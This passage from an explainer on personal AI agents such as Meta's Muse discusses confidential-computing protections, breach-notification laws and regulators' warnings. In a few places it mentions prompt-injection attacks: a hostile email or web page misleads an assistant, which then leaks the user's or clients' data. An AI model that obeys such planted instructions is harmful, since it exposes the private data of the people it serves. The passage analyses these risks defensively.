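Meta has announced an encrypted version of Muse, called the Confidential VM, that would offer similar protection. According to SiliconANGLE, each user's virtual machine would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that even the server's operator can't look into.

Meta aimed to release it before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta had apparently not done so by early December. Axios also reports that Meta may by default use the queries Muse sends to its models, though users can turn this off.

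An always-on agent is harder to protect this way than a feature that summarizes messages. Muse keeps files, memories and logins for months and works while its user is asleep, so the virtual machine presumably has to hold the user's encryption keys whenever it runs. If Meta updates the software overnight, something has to check the new version before it gets the keys. The model also has to run on protected hardware, since it receives the text of Petra's mail.

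Even if all this works, it would help against only some of the attackers described at the beginning.

| Attacker | Would a Confidential VM help? |
|---|---|
| Sender of a hostile email, or owner of a web page | No, because the misled assistant already has access to the data |
| Malware on the user's phone or computer | Hardly, since it could use the open session or steal the keys |
| Intruder or insider at Meta | Yes, if the hardware and the approved software are sound |
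| Authority with a legal demand | Yes, if it asks Meta for the data, but not if it asks the user |

The Confidential VM could make it harder to find the victims of a new attack. If Meta can't see into the virtual machine, it can't search the logs there. The evidence would then be in a record that only the user can open, and most users won't know what to look for.

### Breach notification and regulators

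Laws in many places require companies to report breaches of personal data. The reporting duties most relevant to personal AI assistants differ mainly in what triggers them.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after the organization becomes aware | The regulator |
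| GDPR, for serious cases | A breach likely to put people at high risk | Without undue delay | The people affected |
| California's breach law | Someone acquires certain kinds of unencrypted data without permission | 30 days after discovery, with some exceptions | The residents affected |
| Canada's federal privacy law | A breach with a real risk of significant harm | As soon as feasible | The regulator and the people affected |
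| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product | 24 hours for a first warning | National and EU security authorities |

A flaw alone usually triggers none of these duties. If Meta's records showed that nobody had exploited the flaw in its virtual machines, the company may have had no legal duty to announce it. Users might still have wanted to know, because a company can miss an attack in its records.

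Shared links are less clear, because users had created them and a company could argue that it disclosed nothing without permission. KIberblick warns that a public page with personal data, such as the vacation calendar with employees' names, may be a reportable breach under the GDPR. Muse isn't officially available in Europe, but the same rule would apply to a European company whose staff shared such a page from another assistant.

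California's breach notification law covers data such as Social Security numbers, medical information, and an email address together with its password, but not everything that might hurt someone. If an attacker obtained only the line "wants to leave her job by March" from an assistant's memory, the law would probably not require anyone to tell her.

Reporting deadlines also start only when someone notices the breach. If a criminal had carried out the Gemini calendar attack, the 72-hour period might never have started.

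Regulators have started warning people about personal agents before any large breach. In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority advised people not to use OpenClaw and similar experimental agents on systems with sensitive data, and compared such agents to a Trojan horse. China's industry ministry warned the same month that badly configured OpenClaw installations could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office had said in January that organizations remain responsible for data protection when they use AI agents.

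These warnings are sensible but hard to follow, since an assistant kept away from sensitive data can't read most people's mail. They matter most for software like OpenClaw, which people run themselves, often with no provider watching for attacks or sending notices.

The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal use, but Petra handles her clients' documents for a living. If she worked in the EU and a hostile email made her assistant leak them, she might have to notify the regulator herself within 72 hours. She would need the assistant's activity record to work out whose documents it had sent.
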